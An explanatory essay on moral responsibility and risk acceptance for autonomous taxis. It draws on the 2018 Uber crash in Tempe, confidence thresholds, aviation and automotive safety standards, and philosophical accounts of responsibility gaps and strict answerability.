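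Whether somebody *should* have connected the notes depends on how the company divided its work. If a safety manager had the job of reading both, she may have been negligent. If nobody had that job, an investigator should look at whoever set up the company without it. But the presence of both notes on file is weak evidence that anyone should have connected them. An investigator who already knows about the collision can find the right pair in minutes, but a file of 3,000 notes contains about 4.5 million pairs, and no one could have considered them all beforehand.

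Conversely, an engineer might see a near miss and tell nobody. Everything on file could then support the company's confidence in the system, even though the engineer had a reason to doubt it and was to blame for keeping quiet.

### Moral luck

The taxi company could find itself in any of four situations, depending on whether its confidence was justified and whether anyone comes to harm:

| | A taxi hits a pedestrian | No one comes to harm |
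|---|---|---|
| **Justified confidence** | The company staged many crossings behind large vehicles, made its cars slow down beside them and asked outsiders to review its argument. A taxi still hits someone in conditions that this search missed. | The company did all this, and nobody happened to cross in those conditions. |
| **Unjustified confidence** | The company dropped its tests at dusk to meet a launch date, and a taxi hits the pedestrian behind the lorry. | The company dropped the same tests, but the pedestrian waited at the kerb. |

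In both cells of the bottom row, the manager made the same decision for the same reasons. Most people would blame her more if the taxi hit the pedestrian, although the two cases differ only in what the pedestrian chose to do. Philosophers call this *moral luck*, a term that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made familiar in 1976. If people can be to blame only for what they control, the manager is equally to blame in both cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure also assigns her equal blame, because it ignores outcomes. Zimmerman's compromise is that the manager whose taxi hits the pedestrian is to blame for *more things*, an injury as well as a decision, but is not *more to blame*.

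People may also react more strongly to harm because it is evidence of carelessness. Suppose each of a company's 100 taxis drives 200 kilometres a day, which adds up to 7.3 million kilometres a year. If the company is careless and its cars hit someone behind a lorry once every 20 million kilometres on average, it has a 69% chance of finishing its first year without such a collision. A careful company with a tenth of that rate has a 96% chance. A year without a collision is only 1.4 times as likely for the careful company, so it gives an outsider very little evidence of which kind of company this is. A collision is much stronger evidence, because it is more than eight times as likely for the careless company.

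Someone who knows only that a collision happened can therefore reasonably suspect carelessness. An investigator who can read the test plans and interview the staff has much better evidence of whether the staff were careless, so the collision should count for little in the investigator's judgement of their conduct.

### The reward for not looking

A company that records a doubt can make itself easier to blame. If an analyst notes that the cars were not tested with pedestrians behind reflective vehicles at dusk, and the manager releases them anyway, lawyers will look for that note after a collision. Had the analyst never raised it, the manager could say that the problem had not occurred to anyone. A manager who cares mainly about avoiding blame may therefore prefer not to ask what remains untested.

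Published figures can create a similar temptation. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) mentions a criticism of California's rule that developers must report disengagements every year. The criticism is that a developer could improve its figures by letting the system carry on in situations where it would previously have disengaged, which might make the cars more dangerous.

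The idea of culpable ignorance reduces what people can gain by not looking for problems. A manager who suspects a problem and tells her staff not to test for it resembles the bookkeeper who ignored suspicious entries, so her ignorance does not fully excuse her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers reject the view that only conscious beliefs count, partly because that view would let people escape blame simply by not thinking about whether they were doing wrong.

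But people can also talk themselves out of a suspicion. The encyclopedia describes Susan, whose friends argue that nobody has to pay taxes. She finds their arguments weak but wants to fit in, so she consciously concludes that she shouldn't pay, while still believing deep down that she should. Some philosophers would blame her because she still holds that belief. A manager under pressure to launch might deceive herself in the same way, and an investigator would find the self-deception hard to prove.

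Ignorance may also reduce blame without removing it. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, the doctor was much less to blame for not reading the drug literature than he would have been for reading the warning and prescribing the drug anyway. If he had thought there was a 50% chance of such a warning instead of 5%, his blame for not reading would have been ten times as high, but still lower than for prescribing knowingly. Ignorance reduces blame most for people with weak suspicions, and people can keep their suspicions weak by ceasing to ask questions early enough.

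Culpable ignorance is a better basis for blaming people who deliberately avoid learning about hazards than for blaming people who are merely incurious. A duty to search for hazards, whether or not anyone suspects them, would work better against a lack of curiosity. If an authority requires a hazard analysis and audits it, an auditor can see when nobody has searched and treat that as a failure. The authority would also have to treat doubts that engineers have recorded and properly answered as a sign of care, or engineers will learn to leave doubts out.

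People who fear blame may not be candid with accident investigators. The US National Transportation Safety Board does not assign fault, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages arising from the accident. That gives companies less reason to withhold information from the board, but the rule does not cover a company's own records.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving the car, a modified Volvo. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

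The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching several times. At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It also did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could sometimes predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it consistently classified them as pedestrians, which it never did with Herzberg.

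With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies, in case of a false alarm, and it gave the operator no alert when this second began. When the second ended, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision. For that situation, Uber had designed the system only to give an alert and slow the car gradually, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

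Although the misclassification may have been hard to predict, Uber's engineers had decided to discard earlier positions, to give jaywalkers no goal and to delay braking. They changed all three after the crash. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Tempe is a weak example of a responsibility gap because much of what went wrong came from ordinary design decisions.

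### What Uber knew about the risk

Uber's trainers had foreseen the hazard of jaywalkers. They taught operators to watch for them, and used motorised dummies on a closed course for practice. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing. Yet the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to a board report quoted in Fortune (2019).

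The board's reasoning resembles the argument from known ignorance. It expected a system still in development to make errors, and accepted that classifying objects is hard. It criticised Uber for having too few safeguards against limitations the company should have anticipated. On this view, it was enough to foresee that the software would sometimes misjudge a pedestrian, without foreseeing that it would mistake a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

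Uber also had alternatives. Until the autumn of 2017 it had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both tasks to a single operator, which allowed it to run more cars. It had also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber's engineers solved this by changing the frequency of their radar. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

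Uber did little to find out what it was missing. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. It therefore knew that operators sometimes used their phones, and could easily have learned how often by reviewing more of the recordings.

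These findings place Uber in the cell for unjustified confidence and harm. For months before the crash, it had been in the cell for unjustified confidence without harm. Its cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and the crash history for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian injuries in ten years. By the formula for failure-free driving, 50,000 trips without hitting a pedestrian show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such collisions is below about one in 16,700 trips. Attentive operators may also have prevented some collisions that the software would have caused. Uber had been lucky until Herzberg stepped into the road, and its earlier decisions would have been just as poor if she had not.

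### Who at Uber knew

Most of the board's findings concern the company as a whole and do not show what any particular manager knew, but there is some evidence about individuals. Fortune (2018) reports that a few days before the crash Robbie Miller, an operations manager, emailed a safety warning to the head of the division, other executives and lawyers. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) dates the email to 13 March and quotes his statement that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Miller complained that the company had not properly investigated near misses, according to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he also proposed putting a second person back in each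 car.

Anyone who read this email knew of a serious risk and of an alternative. But the email doesn't show what executives believed when they removed the second operator several months earlier. They had only five days to respond to it, which was long enough to suspend a test programme but not to reform one. Recording a doubt can also increase exposure to blame, since there would be less evidence against the people Robbie Miller warned if he had said nothing.

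### The operator and the criminal case

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. According to the board, she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

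She was looking away, so she did not know that Herzberg was in the road. Attention can drift without anyone choosing it, but starting a video is a choice. The philosophers Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless think a person can be responsible for an unwitting wrong if she knew she was doing something that risked making her forget relevant information. Their reasoning extends to someone who knowingly risks failing to notice a danger.

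The board also pointed out that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and get worse at it as the systems fail less often. It called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk. Uber was better placed than any single operator to learn about the research on this problem and respond to it. That may reduce her blame somewhat, but her fault does not reduce Uber's, because the second operator and the camera reviews were safeguards against this sort of lapse.

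Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide but did not charge the company. Sheila Polk, a county attorney from outside the area, reviewed the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

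Her lawyers said that Uber should share the blame. They also said that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, her distraction came partly from her job, which would make her less blameworthy and Uber more so. Because she pleaded guilty, there was no trial to test this account against the board's.

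The two offences require different levels of awareness, which matters for the epistemic condition. Under Arizona's criminal code, negligent homicide requires a death, but the defendant need only have failed to perceive a serious risk. Endangerment does not require anyone to be hurt, but the defendant must have been aware of the risk and disregarded it. The operator pleaded guilty to the less serious crime, although it requires greater awareness. Her plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking, however, because a plea agreement is a compromise.

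Polk's letter concerned only the corporation's criminal liability, so it does not settle whether any executive was morally to blame. To decide that, an investigator would need to find out who removed the second operator, what that person had heard about operators using their phones, and whether anyone had objected at the time.

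## How much confidence is enough

Evidence may justify 95% confidence that the taxis meet their safety target, but the manager who has to approve their release cannot tell from that evidence whether 95% is enough. That depends partly on how bad it would be to release a dangerous taxi compared with holding back a safe one.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists always face this problem. Part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has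 no defects. Rudner concluded that doing science requires making ethical judgements.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that decisions depend on what is at stake, but denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. He used a standard rule for rational choice: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and choose the action with the highest total. Let p be the manager's confidence that the taxis are acceptably safe, G the gain from releasing safe taxis instead of holding them back, and L the loss from releasing dangerous ones. She should release the taxis if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, or in other words if

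p > L / (L + G)

If L is four times G, she needs more than 80% confidence, and if L is 99 times G, she needs more than 99%. A manager who requires 95% confidence is acting as if releasing dangerous taxis were 19 times as bad as holding back safe ones. More test driving could raise or lower p, but it would not show whether 19 is the right ratio.

Jeffrey argued against Rudner that people may base many different decisions on the same hypothesis. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to give the vaccine to a monkey but too low for a doctor to give it to a child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the batch, she makes the wrong decision for one of them. Jeffrey thought she should instead report the probability and let the doctor and the vet decide.

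Rudner had anticipated this reply and said that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that the scientist need not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that this was a serious difficulty for his view.

Rudner's account fits an engineer who signs a release. She must either release the taxis or not, and her signature covers a particular fleet in a particular city, so the stakes are fairly definite. Jeffrey could agree, since he would count signing as an action. His advice better fits an analyst who estimates the collision rate, because an insurer, the city council and the team planning a service in snow may all need that estimate for different decisions. If the analyst told them only that the taxis were "safe enough", they could not apply their own thresholds.

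Even the analyst cannot always avoid value judgements. If a recording is too blurred to show whether the detector missed somebody, she has to decide whether to count the case as a failure. Her choice may depend on which mistake worries her more, although she can reduce the problem by reporting the result with and without the case counted as a failure.

### More assurance where failure is worse

Engineers demand stronger evidence when more is at stake. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, assigns software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have.

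| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, such as a slightly heavier workload | 26 | 2 |

The tests also become more demanding. For example, a rule might brake a vehicle if the radar or the camera reports an obstacle. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program, so one test in which the radar reports an obstacle is enough to run the braking command. Level B also requires a test in which the vehicle doesn't brake. Neither test would reveal it if the software ignored the camera. At level A, engineers must show that each condition can change the result by itself, so they also need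 a test in which only the camera reports an obstacle.

Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software, though some had come from faulty requirements. This is good evidence that the guidelines work as a whole, but it doesn't show that each level requires the right amount of effort. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be about a hundred times rarer than hazardous ones, yet level A has only two more objectives than level B. The objectives reflect engineers' judgement about how much care is appropriate, and nobody has calculated how much confidence each one adds.

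The standard ISO 26262 sets out a similar scheme for road vehicles, except that level D is the strictest. The taxi's braking software would need much more assurance than its music player. But testing whether all the code has run reveals little about a learned detector, because a few images may run all of it without showing whether the detector's numerical settings will let it recognise a pedestrian at dusk.

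### Four criteria for acceptable risk

Integrity levels help engineers decide how much work to do, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) names *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) as the main criterion in Britain. It requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the safety it would bring. At the rate assumed earlier, a fleet of 100 taxis that drives 36.5 million kilometres in five years would hit about 1.8 people behind reflective lorries. If an extra sensor at £2,000 per car would prevent these collisions, each one prevented would cost about £110,000. An authority that values preventing such an injury at £250,000 would expect the company to fit the sensor. At £20,000 per car, the cost would be more than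 four times that value, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is "grossly" more.

Another criterion, which French railways have used, requires a new transport system to be *at least as good as the existing one* overall. The taxi company would have to show that its service causes no more harm than the human-driven taxis it replaces. More injuries of one kind might be acceptable if injuries of another kind fell by at least as much.

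*Positive risk balance* compares the taxis with human driving. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that authorities should not license automated driving unless it promises to reduce harm. On that wording, matching human drivers is not enough. Koopman and Widen use the term more loosely, for a car that is at least as safe as a human driver and ideally safer.

Autonomous taxis are difficult to compare with human drivers on safety because the two may use different roads. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A taxi that stays on safe roads could therefore look much safer than the average human driver without driving any better.

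*Absence of unreasonable risk* is the prevailing criterion in the United States and the European Union, according to Koopman and Widen. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that industry standards define acceptable risk by "valid societal moral concepts", which leaves a lot to judgement. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how companies should determine whether their cars are ready.

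*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses. Some concern the car's performance, including its predicted collision rate, behaviour near pedestrians and compliance with traffic rules. Others concern the company's work, such as whether it has finished its hazard analyses. No single criterion is sufficient, and failing one seldom determines the outcome. A committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides.

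The board can also attach conditions, such as releasing new software to a few cars first, capping the fleet's mileage, or allowing fewer miles in cities where the company is less certain about the risk. A mileage cap could limit how many people the cars might injure before the company noticed a problem, but it would not make each car less dangerous to the pedestrians it meets.

Waymo's experts set targets before each evaluation. Favarò and her colleagues don't include the targets in their paper, and say that industry and regulators first need to discuss which measures to use. The paper therefore shows outsiders what Waymo examines, but not how good the results must be.

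### An estimate of 10% fewer injuries

Suppose the taxis have had 90 injury collisions, and human drivers would have had 100 over the same distance in the same conditions. The best estimate is a 10% reduction. But if the taxis' collisions are independent and the human figure is exact, the 95% interval runs from 28% fewer collisions to 11% more. An assessor who had no strong opinion beforehand should put the chance that the taxis are more dangerous than human drivers at roughly one in six. If the 10% reduction is real, the company would need almost four times as much driving before it could expect the interval to include only reductions.

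| Criterion | Possible verdict |
|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Reject the taxis if a cheap measure, such as slowing down beside lorries, would prevent more injuries |
| At least as good as the existing system | Accept them if about 80% confidence is enough, but not if the authority wants 95% |
| Positive risk balance | The same, although the criterion would also rule out taxis known to be exactly as safe as human drivers |
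| Absence of unreasonable risk | Perhaps accept a small, closely monitored fleet, but not a large one |

More driving data would not always remove these disagreements. A fleet that is certain to halve injuries has a positive risk balance, but it fails ALARP if the company has refused to fit a cheap sensor that would prevent many of the remaining injuries. A fleet slightly less safe than human drivers might satisfy ALARP, despite lacking a positive risk balance, if the risk is tolerable and every further safety measure would be extremely expensive.

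The total can also fall while one group of road users suffers more injuries. Suppose human drivers' 100 collisions would have injured pedestrians in 20 cases and people in vehicles in 80, while the taxis' figures are 28 and 62. The total is 10% lower, but pedestrian injuries are 40% higher. If the true expected number of pedestrian injuries were still 20, chance would produce 28 or more about one time in twenty, so the company has good reason to investigate. Koopman and Widen cite a European Commission report which recommends that no category of road user face a greater risk, even if total harm falls. By that standard, the taxis would be unacceptable if the increase proved real.

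Koopman and Widen give another example of a misleading 10%. A fleet of driverless taxis has 10% fewer deaths than human-driven cars, but only because the taxis have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. The same taxis would be safer with human drivers. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*, because the braking system makes up for the harm that the computer driver adds. To detect it, the company would have to compare its taxis with similar human-driven cars that have the same braking system.

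### RAND's case for early release

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at RAND, argued that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars could lead to many avoidable deaths. They modelled the effects of allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the early policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions they explored, and in the long term under all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that it could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

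Driverless cars that are 10% safer when released would have to become much safer afterwards to save several hundred thousand lives. RAND's article gives a figure of 35,200 deaths on American roads in one year. If driverless cars replaced every other car immediately and remained exactly 10% safer, they would save about 3,500 lives a year, or 106,000 over 30 years at a constant death toll. It also matters whether regulators can tell that the cars are 10% safer, and the example of 90 collisions shows that this is difficult.

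Koopman and Widen object that early release may transfer risk from future road users to present ones. If the first cars are more dangerous than human drivers but improve with experience, today's pedestrians bear a risk for the benefit of later road users. They call such a decision ethically controversial. Unlike passengers, who can decline to ride in a driverless taxi, pedestrians have not agreed to take part and may get nothing in return.

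A defender of RAND's policy could reply that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, and that delay also exposes people to danger without their consent. This is a good reply if the new cars reduce the risk to pedestrians from the start, but a much weaker one if they increase it at first, because the lives saved later will mostly be other people's.

RAND's policy required only that the cars be 10% safer, so it did not propose releasing cars that were more dangerous overall. But it compared total deaths, which can fall even if more pedestrians die. Koopman and Widen also doubt that the public would accept deaths that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if the total fell. They cite Liu and colleagues (2018), who found that people might tolerate a car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

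Waymo's fleet has since recorded reductions in injuries far larger than 10%, so the debate about whether to accept a marginal improvement now matters more for new companies than for Waymo. A new company can no longer argue that human driving is the only alternative to its own slightly safer cars.

### An argument for ethical acceptability

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes extending safety cases to cover benefits, consent and fairness. The top claim in its template, PRAISE, is that using a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting will be ethically acceptable, which the paper defines to mean that nobody affected could *reasonably reject* the decision to deploy it.

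They illustrate PRAISE with an imaginary robotaxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The developer and the people affected would work through the following steps:

1. **List the benefits to each group.** Passengers may travel more easily, for example, and residents may breathe cleaner air. The developer needs evidence of how likely and how important each benefit is.
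2. **List and control the risks to each group.** A taxi might injure pedestrians or film them without permission, and human taxi drivers might lose their jobs. The developer records the risks that remain.
3. **Check that the service respects people's autonomy.** This includes informed consent, which a trustworthy regulator may give when asking everyone is impractical. It also includes whether the taxi responds to things that matter to people. A woman travelling alone at night may not want it to pick up a drunken stag party.
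4. **Check whether the distribution is fair.** No group should bear only risks, and anyone who bears a risk for very little benefit should receive compensation. The service must not entrench existing inequalities, for instance by being inaccessible to disabled people.
5. **Seek agreement on what remains.** Specialists and representatives of the affected groups compare their intuitions, ethical principles and practical constraints, and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an "unpalatable" compromise.

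Information about the robotaxi and the developer's decisions has to be open enough for people to check each step. If the distribution is fair, nobody can reasonably reject the service, and the top claim follows. Agreement might depend on publishing air-quality data, making streets safer for vulnerable pedestrians and retraining taxi drivers.

PRAISE can settle some disputes. It requires the developer to change or abandon the plan if pedestrians bear a risk and receive nothing, however large the benefits to passengers. This is demanding, since many useful technologies have left some people worse off without compensation.

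It is less decisive when every group benefits in some way. In the example of 90 collisions, eight more collisions injured pedestrians and 18 fewer injured people in vehicles, and the pedestrians might also benefit from cleaner air. The company could say that rejecting the taxis would be unreasonable because total injuries fell. A pedestrians' representative could say that it is unreasonable to put pedestrians at greater risk to make people in cars safer. Porter and colleagues recommend including an independent person, such as an ethicist, and ensuring that powerful groups do not dominate. But if the representative still refuses, someone has to judge whether her refusal is reasonable, which is what the two sides disagreed about in the first place.

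In such cases PRAISE mainly records the dispute, though a precise record may help to resolve it. Once the parties see that they disagree about eight extra collisions with pedestrians, they may find that a lower speed beside parked lorries would prevent most of them. Porter and her co-authors intend PRAISE to aid human judgement, not replace it. They leave open how to measure harms such as anxiety and loss of privacy, and how much of each is tolerable. Their robotaxi service is imaginary, so we cannot tell from it whether real companies and residents would reach agreement this way.

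## Who answers for harm when confidence was justified

Even a fleet that meets every reasonable safety standard will occasionally injure someone, because its developers accepted some residual risk when they released it. Suppose the taxi company searched thoroughly for hazards, acted on what it found and had outsiders review its safety case. A shopfitter then crosses the road carrying a large mirror in front of him. The cameras record a reflection of empty street, the mirror deflects the radar, and a taxi breaks his leg. Assume no competent engineer would have foreseen this before release, and that the taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers would.

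### The gap view

Some philosophers think that nobody is responsible for the shopfitter's injury, and that this is a moral problem. Goetze reconstructs their reasoning. The taxi was the most direct cause, but it has no intentions and cannot respond to moral reasons, so blaming it would be pointless. The engineers worked in large teams long before the collision, which makes it hard to trace the failure to any one of them. None of them could have predicted what the taxi would do when it encountered a mirror.

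Goetze thinks a gap of this kind matters because people who suffer harm need someone to take responsibility for helping them, and because developers could use the uncertainty to accept praise for their machines while avoiding demands to put things right. Praise and blame depend on the same conditions. If the company denies responsibility for the shopfitter's injury because nobody could predict it, it cannot take credit for any particular collision that a taxi avoids. It might reply that it deserves credit for the overall fall in injuries, which it did predict, but it also predicted that some injuries would remain.

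The gap view is harder to defend if we imagine a careful person driving the taxi. She would not have seen the shopfitter either, and few people would think that our moral concepts had failed because nobody was to blame. *The Start Button Problem*, a 2025 preprint, finds no consensus on any solution to the moral gap, but *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Supporters of the gap view therefore have to say what is missing after the taxi's collision that would be present if a careful person had been driving. One plausible answer is a driver who can face the injured man.

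### Blameless accidents and control gaps

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They take the gap view to be that blame is fitting for what a machine did, but nobody can blame any human for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. It must therefore be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the second part of the gap view.

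A supporter of the gap view can avoid the contradiction by saying that people need someone to be responsible, rather than that blame is fitting. A need can exist even when nothing can satisfy it, just as a man lost in the desert needs water even if there is none.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive about why people think they see gaps. People often assume that someone must be to blame for a terrible event, overlooking both good excuses and indirect blame. A driverless car may have no operator, but it has enablers such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. If its engineers were negligent, they are indirectly to blame for a collision, much as a saboteur is to blame for a crash in which someone else was driving. The taxi company's engineers were not negligent, so on this account no one is to blame for the shopfitter's accident.

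The two philosophers think the real danger is a *control gap*, where a machine has less control over what it does than it ought to have, and so exposes people to a morally unacceptable risk. Enablers have a duty to close such gaps, even before anyone is harmed. They might let a human operator intervene effectively, add safety barriers that prevent a collision or soften its effects, or restrict where the machine operates, for instance by keeping autonomous taxis out of crowded shopping streets.

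Critics object that this would make a machine acceptable as soon as it made fewer mistakes than people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher, because we forgive some human weaknesses that a machine need not have.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account has more difficulty with a company whose confidence was justified but mistaken. Suppose the company had good evidence for 95% confidence that its cars met an acceptable limit, but the true collision rate is twice that limit. The cars then have a control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that a control gap in a machine "will be due to a failure on the part of its enablers", yet these enablers did everything anyone could reasonably ask. The two philosophers accept that blameless ignorance is an excuse, so they could say that the company failed in its duty but is not to blame. That would leave a real deficiency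 for which nobody is to blame, which is close to what supporters of the gap view were describing. The excuse would no longer apply once the company had evidence of the higher rate.

### Responsibility through delegation

Porter bases her account of responsibility on delegation. A person who delegates sets a task in motion and authorises a substitute to carry it out. Delegating necessarily means giving up some control over how the task is done and some knowledge of what will happen, so Porter thinks this loss does not cancel the delegator's responsibility. In her view, the results are attributable to the delegator as if the delegator had caused them personally.

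For a self-driving car, Porter finds delegators at three levels: the user who hands over the driving, the regulators who approve the car, and the engineers who settle how it will behave. All of them have to justify their decisions after a harm. To escape blame as well, they must meet three requirements:

- They were not negligent.
- They took account of moral considerations such as fairness, including whether the people at risk also benefit.
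- The delegation served a purpose good enough to justify the risk.

The last requirement is unusually strict. In the example of the car that was slow to detect a child among striped shadows, Porter says the owner would be partly to blame if she was just enjoying the novelty of the car on her way to the supermarket. She might not be to blame if she had chosen it because it was safer or polluted less. Regulators would be to blame if they had approved such cars to show off their country's technology, and engineers would be if the aim was to sell as many cheap cars as possible.

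After the shopfitter's accident, the engineers, the manager and the officials would all have to justify sending driverless taxis onto the streets. If they did it to reduce injuries, they would probably not be to blame.

But suppose a second company releases identical taxis after identical tests, only to beat a competitor. The shopfitter faces the same risk from either fleet. Porter refers both to people's *reasons* for delegating and to the *purpose* the system serves. If blame depends on the reasons, the second company is to blame for an injury that its bad motive did not cause. If blame depends on the purpose, both companies may be excused, and most developers can point to some worthwhile use. Porter expects companies to invent flattering justifications, and replies that persuading the public is different from having a good enough purpose.

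She also considers the objection that her standard is too demanding, since nobody blames a careful motorist who has an accident while going out for ice cream. She answers that machines can fail in surprising ways, that people have little control over them once they are operating, and that every system of the same type may cause the same harm. These are good reasons to demand more of a company with a thousand taxis, but weaker reasons to blame a passenger who would have put pedestrians at greater risk by driving instead.

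### Strict answerability

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to treat the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver is *strictly answerable*, meaning that he owes the family an answer even though he did nothing wrong. On this account, a person is strictly answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

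The driver's answer can be short. He might explain that he took care and that the accident was beyond his control, and acknowledge the family's loss. The family is entitled to hear this from him even if they already know he was not at fault. Unlike strict liability in law, strict answerability lets a driver escape blame by showing he took proper care.

Kiener's argument builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach and fails, the reason does not disappear. He now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or apologising. Similarly, when the lorry driver's precautions fail, the next best thing he can do is answer to the family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of how we react to such accidents, but accepts that it is not conclusive proof.

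Many people may be answerable for one accident with an autonomous car. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that makes the car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the poor grip combine. Carol and Dan each contributed, so each is answerable for the whole crash. In another version, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up. Without that glitch, a fault in Carol's backup system would have had the same effect. Only Dan is answerable in this case, because Carol's system did not actually contribute.

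By this reasoning, the taxi company's hazard analyst, testers and manager all owe the shopfitter an answer, and so may the officials who approved the cars, even though none of them is to blame. Kiener calls this an *abundance* of responsibility and admits that it causes a practical problem. Nobody could call all these people to account, but it would be arbitrary and unfair to pick out a few. One of them can help by volunteering to answer for the accident. If the company's chief executive does so, others can hold her to it without singling her out unfairly.

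Some critics will say that owing an explanation is not really responsibility, or that we still need someone to blame. Kiener asks what blame would add once people reliably answer for the harm they cause. This is a fair challenge in the shopfitter's case, because blaming engineers who did nothing wrong would be unjust.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a more serious difficulty, which is that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it loses its "bite". An apology from the lorry driver means something because he was driving. The shopfitter would get much less from four hundred apologies, including one from a person who labelled some of the training images two years earlier. Kiener allows that people who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer, but not that they have none.

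### Moral entanglement

Goetze accepts that nobody may be to blame for such a harm, but argues that computing professionals should *take* responsibility for it anyway. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they did not understand what being a parent involves.

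Goetze calls this relationship *moral entanglement*. It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. Just as parents help form their child's character, the engineers influenced how the taxi behaves by choosing its training data and deciding when it had learned enough. The engineers should therefore apologise to the shopfitter, explain what happened, help make amends and try to prevent a similar accident.

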